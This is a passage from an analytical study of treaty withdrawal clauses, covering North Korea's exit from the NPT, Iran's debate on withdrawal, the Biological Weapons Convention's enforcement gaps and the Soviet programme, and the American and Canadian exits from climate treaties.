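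The talks that followed Carter's visit produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its reactors and the plant that separated plutonium, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to arrange the supply of two modern power reactors and heavy fuel oil. According to Du Preez and Potter, North Korea also promised to remain a party to the NPT.

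The deal broke down in late 2002. The United States announced in October that North Korea had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons, which North Korean officials later denied. The consortium that supplied the fuel oil stopped deliveries from December. North Korea, still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then ended the freeze, began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December.

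On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal from the NPT". It added that it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons and would use its reactors only for peaceful purposes such as electricity. The Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10* contains the text and other governments' reactions.

### Was one day's notice enough?

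North Korea argued that only one day of its notice period remained, because it had suspended the effect of its 1993 notice on the last day and had never revoked it. Article X does not mention suspension or require the three months to start again afterward. The other parties had also had nearly three months in 1993 to respond, and then ten more years. North Korea regarded the suspension as its half of a bargain. According to a United Nations account of his press conference, its ambassador said that the United States had promised in 1993 and 1994 not to threaten his country with nuclear weapons and had broken that promise.

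The opposing arguments are stronger. A state that has promised to remain a party, as North Korea did in 1994, cannot easily maintain that its old notice is still one day from taking effect. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice but does not provide for pausing one. If pausing were allowed, any party could give notice, pause it a day before it took effect, and keep a one-day exit available indefinitely. The Security Council would then lose the three months that the drafters meant it to have.

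Bunn and Timerbaev also point out that if North Korea revived its 1993 notice, it revived the reasons in that notice too, and an exercise held in 1993 could not explain an exit in 2003. North Korea's letter of January 2003 made newer and more serious complaints, that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive strike. But a state that relies on new events must give a new notice with a full three months, and North Korea was still relying on the date of its 1993 notice.

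Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, said on the day of the announcement that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months. The international lawyer Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, was less sure. He read the notice requirement as a promise rather than a condition of a valid exit. North Korea could then have left at once, but would have owed reparation to any state that could show harm from the missing notice. This reading seems hard to accept because it would make the notice period optional, with only a small and uncertain liability for ignoring it. It also conflicts with the general rule that a state which ignores a treaty's exit conditions remains a party.

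The argument over the one day affects only the period from 11 January to 10 April 2003, because by then three months had passed however the notice period is counted. Whether the exit was valid after that depends on North Korea's reasons, and on this point Kirgis is more convincing than Bunn and Timerbaev. He points out that Article X lets the withdrawing state judge its own reasons, so it does not matter whether the American threat was real.

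### Why the depositaries stayed silent

Du Preez and Potter wrote in April 2003 that most observers expected North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty to take effect on 10 April, although neither the depositaries nor the other parties had said it would. The three depositary governments had jointly questioned North Korea's reasons for withdrawing in 1993, but they made no similar joint finding in 2003.

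Article X does not give the depositaries the task of deciding whether North Korea had left, and a depositary is normally supposed to refer disagreements about a treaty to the parties. Either answer would also have been awkward. If the depositaries had declared that North Korea had left, they would have accepted its exit and the end of its safeguards. Declaring it still a party would have left the treaty with a member openly building nuclear weapons and put the depositaries under pressure to act, which Russia did not want. The depositaries did not explain themselves, so this is a guess at their motives.

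The United States can accuse North Korea of breaking the treaty without deciding whether the country is still a party, which has made it useful to leave that question open. Hiroshima for Peace cites a 2017 US State Department report that found North Korea was already violating Articles II and III, on acquiring weapons and accepting safeguards, when it announced its withdrawal.

North Korea's status keeps coming up at the conferences that review the NPT every five years. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) listed it among the main concerns for that year's conference. Euronews (2026) reported that while the parties were meeting in New York in spring 2026, North Korea's envoy to the United Nations said the treaty did not bind his country. He complained that the United States and its allies were questioning North Korea's status. By then North Korea had carried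 out six nuclear tests and probably had dozens of warheads.

### What the Security Council did before the 2006 test

In January 2003 the Security Council's president circulated North Korea's withdrawal letter to the other members. UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003) quotes him as saying that members had not yet discussed the letter and would hold consultations the following week. ElBaradei told reporters that diplomacy had "a matter of weeks" before the case would have to go to the Council. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Council on 12 February.

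The Council met in private on 9 April, one day before the exit was generally expected to take effect, and adopted nothing. Its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern" and would follow developments. China had blocked a critical statement the day before, arguing that it would complicate diplomacy. Du Preez and Potter mention other obstacles: the Council was bitterly divided over the war in Iraq; Pakistan, a member, had reportedly traded nuclear and missile technology with North Korea; and North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The United States helped put the matter on the agenda but did not press for action.

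China then hosted negotiations, which later included Japan, Russia and South Korea. In July 2006, after North Korea launched several missiles, the Council adopted Resolution 1695, which urged the country to return to the NPT. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test that October, three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal.

The Council responded quickly to the test with Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and required North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes. The resolution also ordered North Korea to act in line with the obligations that apply to NPT parties, without settling whether it was still a party. The Council had the power to do the same in 2003 but lacked China's agreement.

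The American government played down North Korea's withdrawal. The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, called it "secondary" to the country's admission that it had been violating the treaty. When a journalist asked what practical difference the withdrawal made, given that the inspectors had already left, a State Department spokesman talked about North Korea's isolation.

*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026), a study of the case up to 2003, defends the treaty by arguing that inspections exposed the violations and gave other states a basis for acting, even though they could not stop North Korea from leaving. The events of 1992 support this, since inspectors found the plutonium discrepancy soon after they arrived. But exposing a violation did little when the Council would not act, and North Korea's exit ended the legal basis for further inspections.

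### How exit ends inspections

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all the nuclear material in the country. Article 26 of North Korea's agreement, which Kirgis quotes, keeps it in force "as long as" the country is party to the NPT. This wording is standard, so inspections under other such states' agreements would also lose their legal basis if those states left the treaty.

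Bunn and Rhinelander note that the treaty is usually read as permitting states without nuclear weapons to separate plutonium and enrich uranium to a high level, provided that they do not make weapons with the material. Both materials can be used in reactor fuel or in bombs. Under this reading, a state could build an enrichment plant, declare it, and accumulate enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs under inspection without breaking the treaty. If it then gave notice of withdrawal, inspectors would lose their right of access three months later, and the state would still have the uranium.

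A state in that position would have a very short breakout time, which is the time it needs after leaving the treaty to obtain what the treaty forbade. Producing the fissile material is usually the hardest part of making a bomb, and the state would have done that while still complying with the treaty.

North Korea did not follow this path exactly, since it had hidden part of its programme and the IAEA had found it in breach long before it left. But it kept the spent fuel it had produced while a party to the treaty. By April 2003, according to du Preez and Potter, it had restarted its reactor and reportedly begun moving spent fuel towards the plant that could separate the plutonium.

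An older kind of safeguards agreement avoids the problem because it covers particular facilities or supplies and does not depend on NPT membership. North Korea signed one in 1977, but it covered only two small research facilities, not the larger plants that North Korea later built for itself at Yongbyon.

### Proposed repairs and their weak points

Most proposals for fixing the clause come from the two years before the 2005 NPT conference. They try to work around Article X because amending it is close to impossible.

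Several proposals would have the Security Council respond automatically when a state withdraws. ElBaradei suggested that the Council automatically review every notice of withdrawal. A panel of former ministers and presidents, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, wanted notice to prompt immediate checks on whether the state had complied with the treaty. A group organised by Stanford and Princeton universities wanted the Council to announce in advance that a state would be threatening the peace if it left and made weapons with material or plants it had acquired as a party. The group also wanted the Council to prepare a series of escalating measures. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, has proposed that the Council adopt a binding resolution, before any crisis, that would apply to any state that withdrew after the IAEA had found it in breach.

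The objection is that a permanent member can veto sanctions. A review can begin automatically, but sanctions need a vote, and China opposed them in both 1993 and 2003. Goldschmidt proposes holding the vote before anyone knows which state it will affect, when a permanent member has no ally to protect. That might work for imposing the duty to accept inspectors, but it would not guarantee that the Council enforced the duty later. In Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, the Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", but it did not specify what it would do.

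The immediate checks the panel suggested could take much longer than the three-month notice period. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's initial report.

Germany proposed in 2004 that a state should not be allowed to withdraw from the NPT while it is violating the treaty, and Bunn and Rhinelander supported this. In 1993, such a rule would have given North Korea a reason to give notice before it was found in breach. It gave notice on 12 March, and the IAEA's Board did not find it in breach until 1 April. The rule would have applied to North Korea's second attempt, in 2003. The objection is that Article X contains no such condition, so a conference declaration could hardly bind a state that rejected it, and an order from the Security Council would again depend on no permanent member vetoing it.

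**Safeguards that survive exit.** Germany also wanted nuclear equipment, technology and know-how that a state had obtained through membership to remain under IAEA safeguards permanently. The Stanford-Princeton group had a similar aim for materials and plants. In Resolution 1887, the Security Council asked exporters to make continued safeguards a condition of sale. This is the most practical version because the buyer agrees to it in a separate contract, but it does not cover plants that a state builds itself, and inspectors cannot seal know-how. A more basic problem is that a state may not comply. North Korea was still bound by its safeguards agreement when it cut the seals and expelled the inspectors in December 2002. A duty that outlasted the treaty would have made its later conduct illegal too, but would not have given inspectors a way to return.

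**Return of supplied equipment.** France proposed that a state that withdrew should stop using the nuclear materials, plants and technology it had acquired from other countries while it was a party, and should return them. Resolution 1887 again left this to exporters, encouraging them to include a right to demand return in their contracts.

Bunn and Rhinelander support a related ban on use, but their account of North Korea shows that a duty of return might have achieved little there. Soviet help began in the 1950s, decades before North Korea joined the treaty. North Korea copied the reactor that produced its plutonium from a British one whose design was public, and the uranium probably came from its own mines, so it would have had almost nothing to send back. The proposal would do more against a state that had bought its plants abroad, although a reactor that has been running for years is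 hard to ship back.

**Liability for earlier breaches.** France wanted states to remain responsible for violations they had committed before leaving, and the Security Council affirmed this in Resolution 1887. This was the easiest proposal to agree on because it restates the general law of treaties. But to hold a former party liable, other states have to prove what it did, and the inspectors who could have gathered the proof may be gone. For example, the IAEA never established how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992.

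Bunn and Rhinelander warned in 2005 that an exit without consequences would encourage other states to leave. They were thinking mainly of Iran. No other state has left in the more than twenty years since North Korea announced its withdrawal, which counts against the stronger predictions, though it may only mean that few states wanted to leave.

### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Iran has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the power reactor at Bushehr, but not into the bombed ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Israel and the United States began a second round of strikes at the end of February 2026. Antena 3's *Iranul plănuiește retragerea din tratatul care interzice producerea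 de noi arme nucleare*, a Romanian news report, says the war has made it impossible for the IAEA to continue its weekly checks of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium.

On 28 March, the Iranian parliament announced that it and other bodies were urgently considering withdrawal from the treaty. According to *Iran may withdraw from Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, parliament complained that the United States and Israel were striking Iranian sites without condemnation from the IAEA. It denied that leaving would be a step towards a bomb and said the aim was to stop American and Israeli spying.

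The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2026. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible", and President Masoud Pezeshkian said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. The Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China had joined Iran in declaring that the report had no legal basis.

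Eleven days after the vote, Iran's state broadcaster Press TV reported that members of parliament had submitted a withdrawal bill (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). The same day, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that American and Israeli actions "allow us to withdraw". He added that Iran had not decided to withdraw and that the decision depended on how Washington behaved.

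Calls to leave the treaty grew louder in the autumn. Khatiri (2026) describes the debate in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, written for the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group. On 24 October the hardline Paydari Front called for withdrawal and argued that the recent wars had shown that Iran needed nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A former foreign minister, Manuchehr Mottaki, claimed that all 290 members of parliament would support leaving if the Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, agreed. Others disagreed publicly, including a member of parliament's national security committee, who warned that leaving would look like a move towards a bomb and help Iran's opponents organise against it.

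On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that appoints the Supreme Leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal and review Iran's defence doctrine. Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), published that day, attributed such calls to a loss of confidence in international safeguards after the attacks.

On 23 November, Iranian Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that no decision to withdraw had reached the ministry and that Iran was still a party, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* also found no sign that Iran had sent a notice. Also on 23 November, the chairman of parliament's national security commission said that bills were drafted and registered and that members would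 pass them quickly once the state had decided (TASS, *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Parliament does not make that decision by itself, and even if it passed a law, withdrawal would not begin until Iran gave formal notice.

### Are attacks on inspected sites "extraordinary events"?

Iran would have a better case for leaving than North Korea had in 1993. The bombing of safeguarded nuclear plants is obviously related to the treaty's subject, while an annual military exercise was not. Such attacks are also rare. Israel bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, another NPT party, in 1981, and Iraq stayed in the treaty. After two rounds of bombing, Iran could plausibly say that its supreme interests are in danger, especially as the NPT's negotiators seem to have regarded war as a situation in which a state might leave.

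Iran could probably still rely on the strikes of June 2025 in a withdrawal notice sent in 2027 or later, because Article X sets no time limit on the events a state may cite.

Iran's case is weaker on good faith. It was already refusing inspections when the Board found it in breach, although it blames the strikes for the refusal. Its politicians have also given conflicting reasons for leaving. Parliament said in March that leaving had nothing to do with building a bomb, while the Paydari Front wants to leave because it thinks Iran needs one. According to Report's *Iran says US, Israeli actions could justify withdrawal from NPT* (2026), Rezaei said the decision would depend on American conduct and, in the same remarks, listed Iran's terms for ending the war, which include the release of its frozen assets and an end to a naval blockade. These remarks make the threat to leave look partly like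 a bargaining tool, as North Korea's notice was in 1993.

None of this would stop Iran from leaving. Other parties could only criticise its reasons, as the depositaries did in 1993. The United States, one of those depositaries, carried out some of the attacks that Iran would cite.

The Security Council could still act if it found a threat to the peace, but agreement would be difficult. The United States could veto any resolution that blamed the strikes, and Russia or China could veto new measures against Iran. Even without new Council action, some of Iran's duties might survive withdrawal. According to the Arms Control Association, the Council's earlier resolutions requiring Iran to halt certain nuclear work and cooperate with the IAEA came back into effect in 2025. These resolutions rest on the UN Charter, so leaving the NPT would not release Iran from them.

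Iran's partners may restrain it more than the clause does. In late September, *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* (Melnikova, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, argued against expecting Iran to leave soon and reported that neither Russia nor China supported its leaving. Both had voted against reporting Iran to the Council earlier that month, and Iran would need at least one of them to block new sanctions if it gave notice.

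## The Biological Weapons Convention: no withdrawals, but violations from within

No state has left the BWC since it entered into force in March 1975, although Article XIII offers the same three-month exit that North Korea used to leave the NPT. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, counts 189 parties and notes that no independent body inspects them. The lack of withdrawals is weak evidence that governments have kept the treaty, because the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, ran the largest known biological weapons programme while it was a party.

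### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and expanded its weapons work soon afterwards. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe an older programme run by the armed forces and a newer one that used genetic engineering, for example to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Much of the newer work took place in Biopreparat, a network of officially civilian institutes and factories that secretly developed weapons.

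By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that a single plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had the capacity to produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run. These figures are uncertain because the Russian military has kept its records closed, so historians depend heavily on Alibek and other former insiders.

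Other governments had clues. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the convention since the Soviet Union signed it, according to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a comparison of six arms-control agreements.

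The Americans had been right about the Soviet programme, but in 1981 they also accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins in "yellow rain", a substance that fell on villages in Southeast Asia. Later research made this unlikely, and the yellow spots were probably bee droppings.

A secret programme on this scale would easily have qualified as an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject, yet no party cited it as a reason to leave. *The Irreversibility Paradox* attributes the American decision to stay to a lack of interest in having such weapons. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed, so leaving would only have restored an option it had already rejected.

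South Africa, another party, ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s. Iraq, which many accounts also list as a violator, had only signed the convention when it did most of its weapons work, and did not ratify it until 1991. Its case is more useful as evidence about inspections, because United Nations inspectors had far wider powers after the 1991 Gulf War than any arms-control treaty provides, and Iraq still did not admit to an offensive programme until 1995.

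### Why cheating costs less than leaving

A government that wants biological weapons can give notice under Article XIII or stay in the convention and build them secretly. Giving notice tells every other party and the Security Council that it is probably about to build them. They then have three months to threaten sanctions, direct their intelligence services at its laboratories and start stocking vaccines. Biological weapons are also much less useful against a target that expects them.

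A government that secretly violates a treaty suffers a penalty only if it is caught. Let E be the harm it would suffer from leaving openly, D the harm from being exposed as a cheat, and p the chance of exposure. A government that considers only these factors will cheat rather than leave whenever p × D is less than E. If exposure would do twice as much harm as leaving openly, the government will still cheat as long as the chance of exposure is below one half.

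Inspections would raise p, and the BWC has none. Biological work is also unusually easy to hide, since the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. A programme can also destroy its stocks and regrow them later from a few frozen samples. Under the NPT, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal within weeks of a demand for a special inspection. Nobody can demand an inspection under the BWC, so a violator never has to choose between admitting inspectors, refusing them and leaving the treaty.

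Violators have also faced few consequences when exposed. After the Soviet programme came to light, the United States and Britain negotiated with Russia, and in September 1992 the three countries agreed to visits to one another's sites. The visits ended within a few years, and Western experts never got into Russia's main military laboratories.

A state that wanted biological weapons as a deterrent would have more reason to leave the treaty openly, because a weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. No party has withdrawn, which suggests that none has wanted the weapons for that purpose badly enough to say so.

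### Consultation and complaint: Articles V and VI

Article V requires parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems that arise under the convention. Later review conferences added a procedure that lets any party call a formal meeting of all parties. Cuba used it in 1997, claiming that an American aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects on the island. The United States denied it, and the parties could not establish what had happened.

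The parties also agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their biological defence laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports are not legally binding. *The Irreversibility Paradox* records that only 35 states filed one in 2003, and that 98 of 185 parties did in 2022, the most up to that year. A violator can leave its weapons work out of the report, as the Soviet Union did.

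Article VI allows a party that finds another in breach to complain to the Security Council and submit its evidence. If the Council opens an investigation, the parties must cooperate with it. But the Council does not have to open one, and the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself, so Article VI was almost useless against it.

Russia is the only state to have used Article VI. Since invading Ukraine in early 2022, it had claimed that Ukrainian laboratories were developing biological weapons with American money. In September 2022 it called a consultative meeting under Article V, which ended without agreement. In October it complained to the Security Council and proposed a commission to investigate Ukraine and the United States. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained, so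 it had too few votes to pass even without a veto.

The Council never investigated, so the vote did not formally clear Ukraine or the United States. But the evidence against them was poor. The United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about such a violation, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant acknowledges in a 2026 report. Wikipedia's article on the convention calls the claim a debunked conspiracy theory.

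The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of a biological weapon without a vote in the Security Council. This power does not cover development or stockpiling, the subject of most accusations under the BWC. *In the Crosshairs of Geopolitical Tensions*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports that Russia twice proposed a General Assembly resolution on this mechanism and that other states defeated it both times, the first time with 63 votes against.

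### Current accusations

The United States makes its accusations mainly in an annual compliance report. The 2025 edition, which covers 2024, has BWC entries for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia (U.S. State Department, 2025). According to The Washington Times (2025), the State Department alleges in it that China's military continued research on pathogens and toxins with possible military uses, partly with the help of AI, and that work in the other three countries raises concerns about their compliance.

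The American allegation against Russia is the most serious of these. In April 2021 the department stated outright for the first time that Russia had an offensive programme and was violating the treaty. The Georgetown Journal article points out that the United States did not formally raise this under the convention. It could have called an Article V meeting, but it might have had to reveal intelligence sources to make its case, and Russia could have vetoed any further action in the Council. Most of the evidence is therefore not public. The Soviet record makes the allegation believable but does not prove that the programme continues today.

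Russia has kept up its own accusations. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, released documents on American funding for foreign laboratories, about 40 of them in Ukraine. Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, who heads Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection troops, said this confirmed a violation. In *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he cites stocks of cholera, tularaemia and brucellosis at an institute in Kharkiv and argues that they do not match Ukraine's current health problems.

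This is weak evidence of a weapons programme. All three diseases occur naturally, and laboratories keep samples to diagnose them. Article I of the BWC bans agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a list of pathogens proves little without the quantities and the purpose. Últimas Noticias' *Demuestran que el Pentágono respaldó el desarrollo de armas biológicas en Ucrania* reports that Gabbard warned about limited supervision of experiments with dangerous viruses, which is a safety complaint. Russia still repeated its accusations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn and complained that the United States would not answer its questions.

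In May 2026 Russia also accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* says that Germany's failure to submit its yearly report in 2026, for the first time in forty years, reinforced the suspicion. But a missing report may have many causes, and dozens of states fail to file one every year. The council makes a broader and more persuasive argument that without verification the convention is turning into a place for political accusations, although Russia has done much to cause this.

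### Verification talks in Geneva

The parties have tried to add verification before. A group of government experts examined 21 possible measures in the early 1990s, and a special conference in September 1994 agreed on a mandate to negotiate. Talks on a protocol that would provide for declarations and laboratory visits lasted until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, find it hard to avoid concluding that the next two decades were wasted.

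Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the general difficulty in work that *The Irreversibility Paradox* draws on. An inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but what it reveals may also make the inspected state easier to attack. In biological defence, a record of which vaccines a country lacks would help an attacker choose a disease. This objection is strongest against detailed inspections of defence laboratories and weaker against basic declarations of where the laboratories are.

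The current talks began in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the convention. Compliance and verification is one of seven subjects on its agenda. After its ninth session, in August 2026, the group had one session of five days left to finish its report for the 2027 review conference. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates made progress on a body to review new science, including how often it would report, but remained far apart on whether states may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. The group needs consensus, so a dispute over exports can hold up any agreement on verification.

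President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI-based system for verifying the BWC. *The Invisible Inspectors*, from the newsletter Malone News, supports the idea and describes software that would look for signs of weapons work in DNA databases, scientific papers, equipment purchases and orders for synthetic DNA. This might produce useful leads, but a state could keep its military laboratory's purchases and results out of those records, and somebody would still have to visit the laboratory to confirm a suspicion. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, warned in December 2025 that AI could also help states hide their work from such checks.

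### What would still bind a state that left

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 would still forbid a state that left the BWC from using biological weapons in war. The protocol has no exit clause, so leaving it would be harder than leaving the BWC. But it applies only between its parties. Many of them joined with a reservation that allowed them to retaliate in kind, or released them from the ban if an enemy or its allies broke it. Many states, but not all, have since withdrawn these reservations. The protocol also does not prohibit making or storing the weapons.

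Customary law fills part of the gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2005 study of the customary rules of war, concluded that the ban on using biological weapons binds every state, in civil wars as well as international ones. A reservation to the Geneva Protocol does not exempt a state from a customary rule. It is less clear that custom also forbids developing or possessing biological weapons. Nearly every state has accepted that duty through the BWC, so it is hard to tell whether they would consider themselves bound without it.

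Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds all UN members, whether or not they have joined the BWC. It forbids them to help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass laws and control sensitive materials to prevent this. A state that left the BWC would therefore still have to keep pathogens away from terrorists, although the resolution does not forbid the state's own weapons programme.

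Toxins are an exception because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers them too. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) mentions a report by European governments at the Munich Security Conference that someone had used epibatidine, a nerve poison found in certain frogs. A state that left the BWC still could not lawfully make such a poison as a weapon if it remained a party to the chemical treaty, which also has inspectors. However, it could probably develop, produce and store anthrax or smallpox weapons lawfully once its three months' notice ended. The BWC's prohibition of these activities is its main addition to the 1925 ban.

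### Three explanations for the absence of exits

The most hopeful explanation is that states regard biological weapons as shameful. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) calls them "inherently reprehensible" because they are unpredictable and indiscriminate. This explanation fits the fact that no government today openly claims to have them, whereas several boast of their nuclear weapons. Even the Soviet Union hid and denied its programme. But a government may hide a programme because it fears the consequences of exposure, including disgrace, without sharing the moral objection.

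Another explanation is that the weapons are not very useful. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. President Nixon had received similar advice when he ended the American programme in 1969, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. But the Soviet Union had just as many reasons to lose interest, and it spent heavily on biological weapons for another twenty years.

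States may also stay in the Biological Weapons Convention because it has no inspections to escape. This explanation fits the Soviet case best, and it would fit Russia today if the American allegation is true. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has had inspectors since 1997 and no state has left it either. Syria remained a party even after international investigators blamed its forces for chemical attacks. However, no party has ever demanded a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, so the treaty's toughest provision has never put a member under pressure to leave.

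Evidence of several kinds could separate these explanations:

- Government archives could show whether leaders who considered biological weapons and decided against them were worried about disgrace or thought the weapons would not work.
- If biotechnology made the weapons more precise and states still showed no interest, low military value would no longer explain their restraint, and the case for a strong norm would improve.
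- If the parties made inspections compulsory, departures or refusals by states under suspicion would support the view that they had stayed because nobody was checking.

The last test may never happen, because a government with something to hide could stay in the BWC and refuse to join a new inspection protocol.

Few of the 189 parties have ever tried to make biological weapons, so low interest probably explains why most of them stay in the treaty. The few that might want these weapons matter much more to the treaty's purpose, and the lack of inspections better explains why they stay.

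### Can a ban be made irreversible?

*The Irreversibility Paradox* defines irreversibility as a limit on a state's capacity to rearm, and treats it as a matter of degree. Disarmament is much easier to reverse if a state has destroyed its weapons but kept its factories than if it has destroyed both. The paradox is that governments want the other side's disarmament to be permanent while keeping a way out for themselves. Exit clauses are the usual compromise, and many states would not join without them.

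The article concludes that more flexible agreements last longer. The support for this is thin, because the article describes only one of its six cases, the BWC, as still in force and working relatively well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had the same kind of exit clause as the BWC, and the United States used it to leave in 2019. The article also quotes the arms-control specialist Pavel Podvig, who thinks agreements to stop producing plutonium lasted because neither side needed more of it. A similar lack of demand for biological weapons could explain the BWC's survival just as well as flexibility does.

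Other scholars doubt that arms control is the right model for a permanent ban. Kjølv Egeland, whom the article cites, suggests studying how societies abolished practices they had come to see as morally wrong, such as slavery. On this view, a ban becomes hard to reverse when governments no longer consider the practice an option.

However, a ban on biological weapons is technically easy to reverse. States can destroy stocks and close factories, but they keep their microbiologists and vaccine plants, and often keep the pathogens for medical research. Some specialists therefore consider disarmament irreversible enough if a country "cannot reverse its commitment without the observing country being made aware". The BWC does not meet even this lower standard, because the Soviet Union reversed its commitment almost at once and the other parties had no proof for well over a decade.

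## The Paris Agreement and Kyoto Protocol: the exits of the United States and Canada

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the period in which it had promised to cut its emissions. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. It has also given notice that it is leaving the UNFCCC, the parent treaty of both. No other state has left any of these three treaties.

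Climate treaties do not require a state to give reasons for leaving, so governments did not argue over whether these exits were valid, unlike with North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The useful evidence from these exits is their timing and what changed afterwards.

| Exit | Treaty in force for the state | Earliest possible notice | Notice given | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
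| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | 16 February 2005 | 16 February 2008 | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 |
| United States, Paris Agreement (first exit) | 4 November 2016 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| United States, Paris Agreement (second exit) | 19 February 2021 | 19 February 2024 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| United States, UNFCCC | 21 March 1994 | 21 March 1997 | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

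### The first American exit from Paris

President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the three-year lock-in barred it from giving notice before November 2019. In August 2017 his ambassador to the United Nations, Nikki Haley, wrote that the country would give notice "as soon as it is eligible to do so" unless it found suitable terms for staying. The depositary circulated her letter in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2017). The letter was only a statement of intent, so it did not start the notice period.

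The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on the first possible day and left a year later, the day after the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden, who won that election, signed the country's new acceptance of the agreement on his first day in office. The United States became a party again thirty days later, on 19 February 2021.

The lock-in shortened the American absence to 107 days. With only a one-year wait, a notice in June 2017 would have taken effect in June 2018, and the United States would have been outside the agreement for about two years and eight months before Biden brought it back.

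This worked only because the government did not use the quicker route of leaving the UNFCCC, the Paris Agreement's parent treaty. Doing so would have taken the United States out of both treaties by the middle of 2018. According to E&E News, the White House considered this route on the morning of Trump's speech and decided against it.

The delay kept the United States in the agreement but did much less to keep its policy in line with it. Trump said in the same speech that the United States would "cease all implementation", and he could do so before the exit because each party sets its own emissions target and there is no penalty for missing it. In 2017 the United States paid nothing to the UNFCCC or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and E&E News reports that it gave far less in the next two years than it had under President Obama. It also stopped paying into the Green Climate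 Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change.

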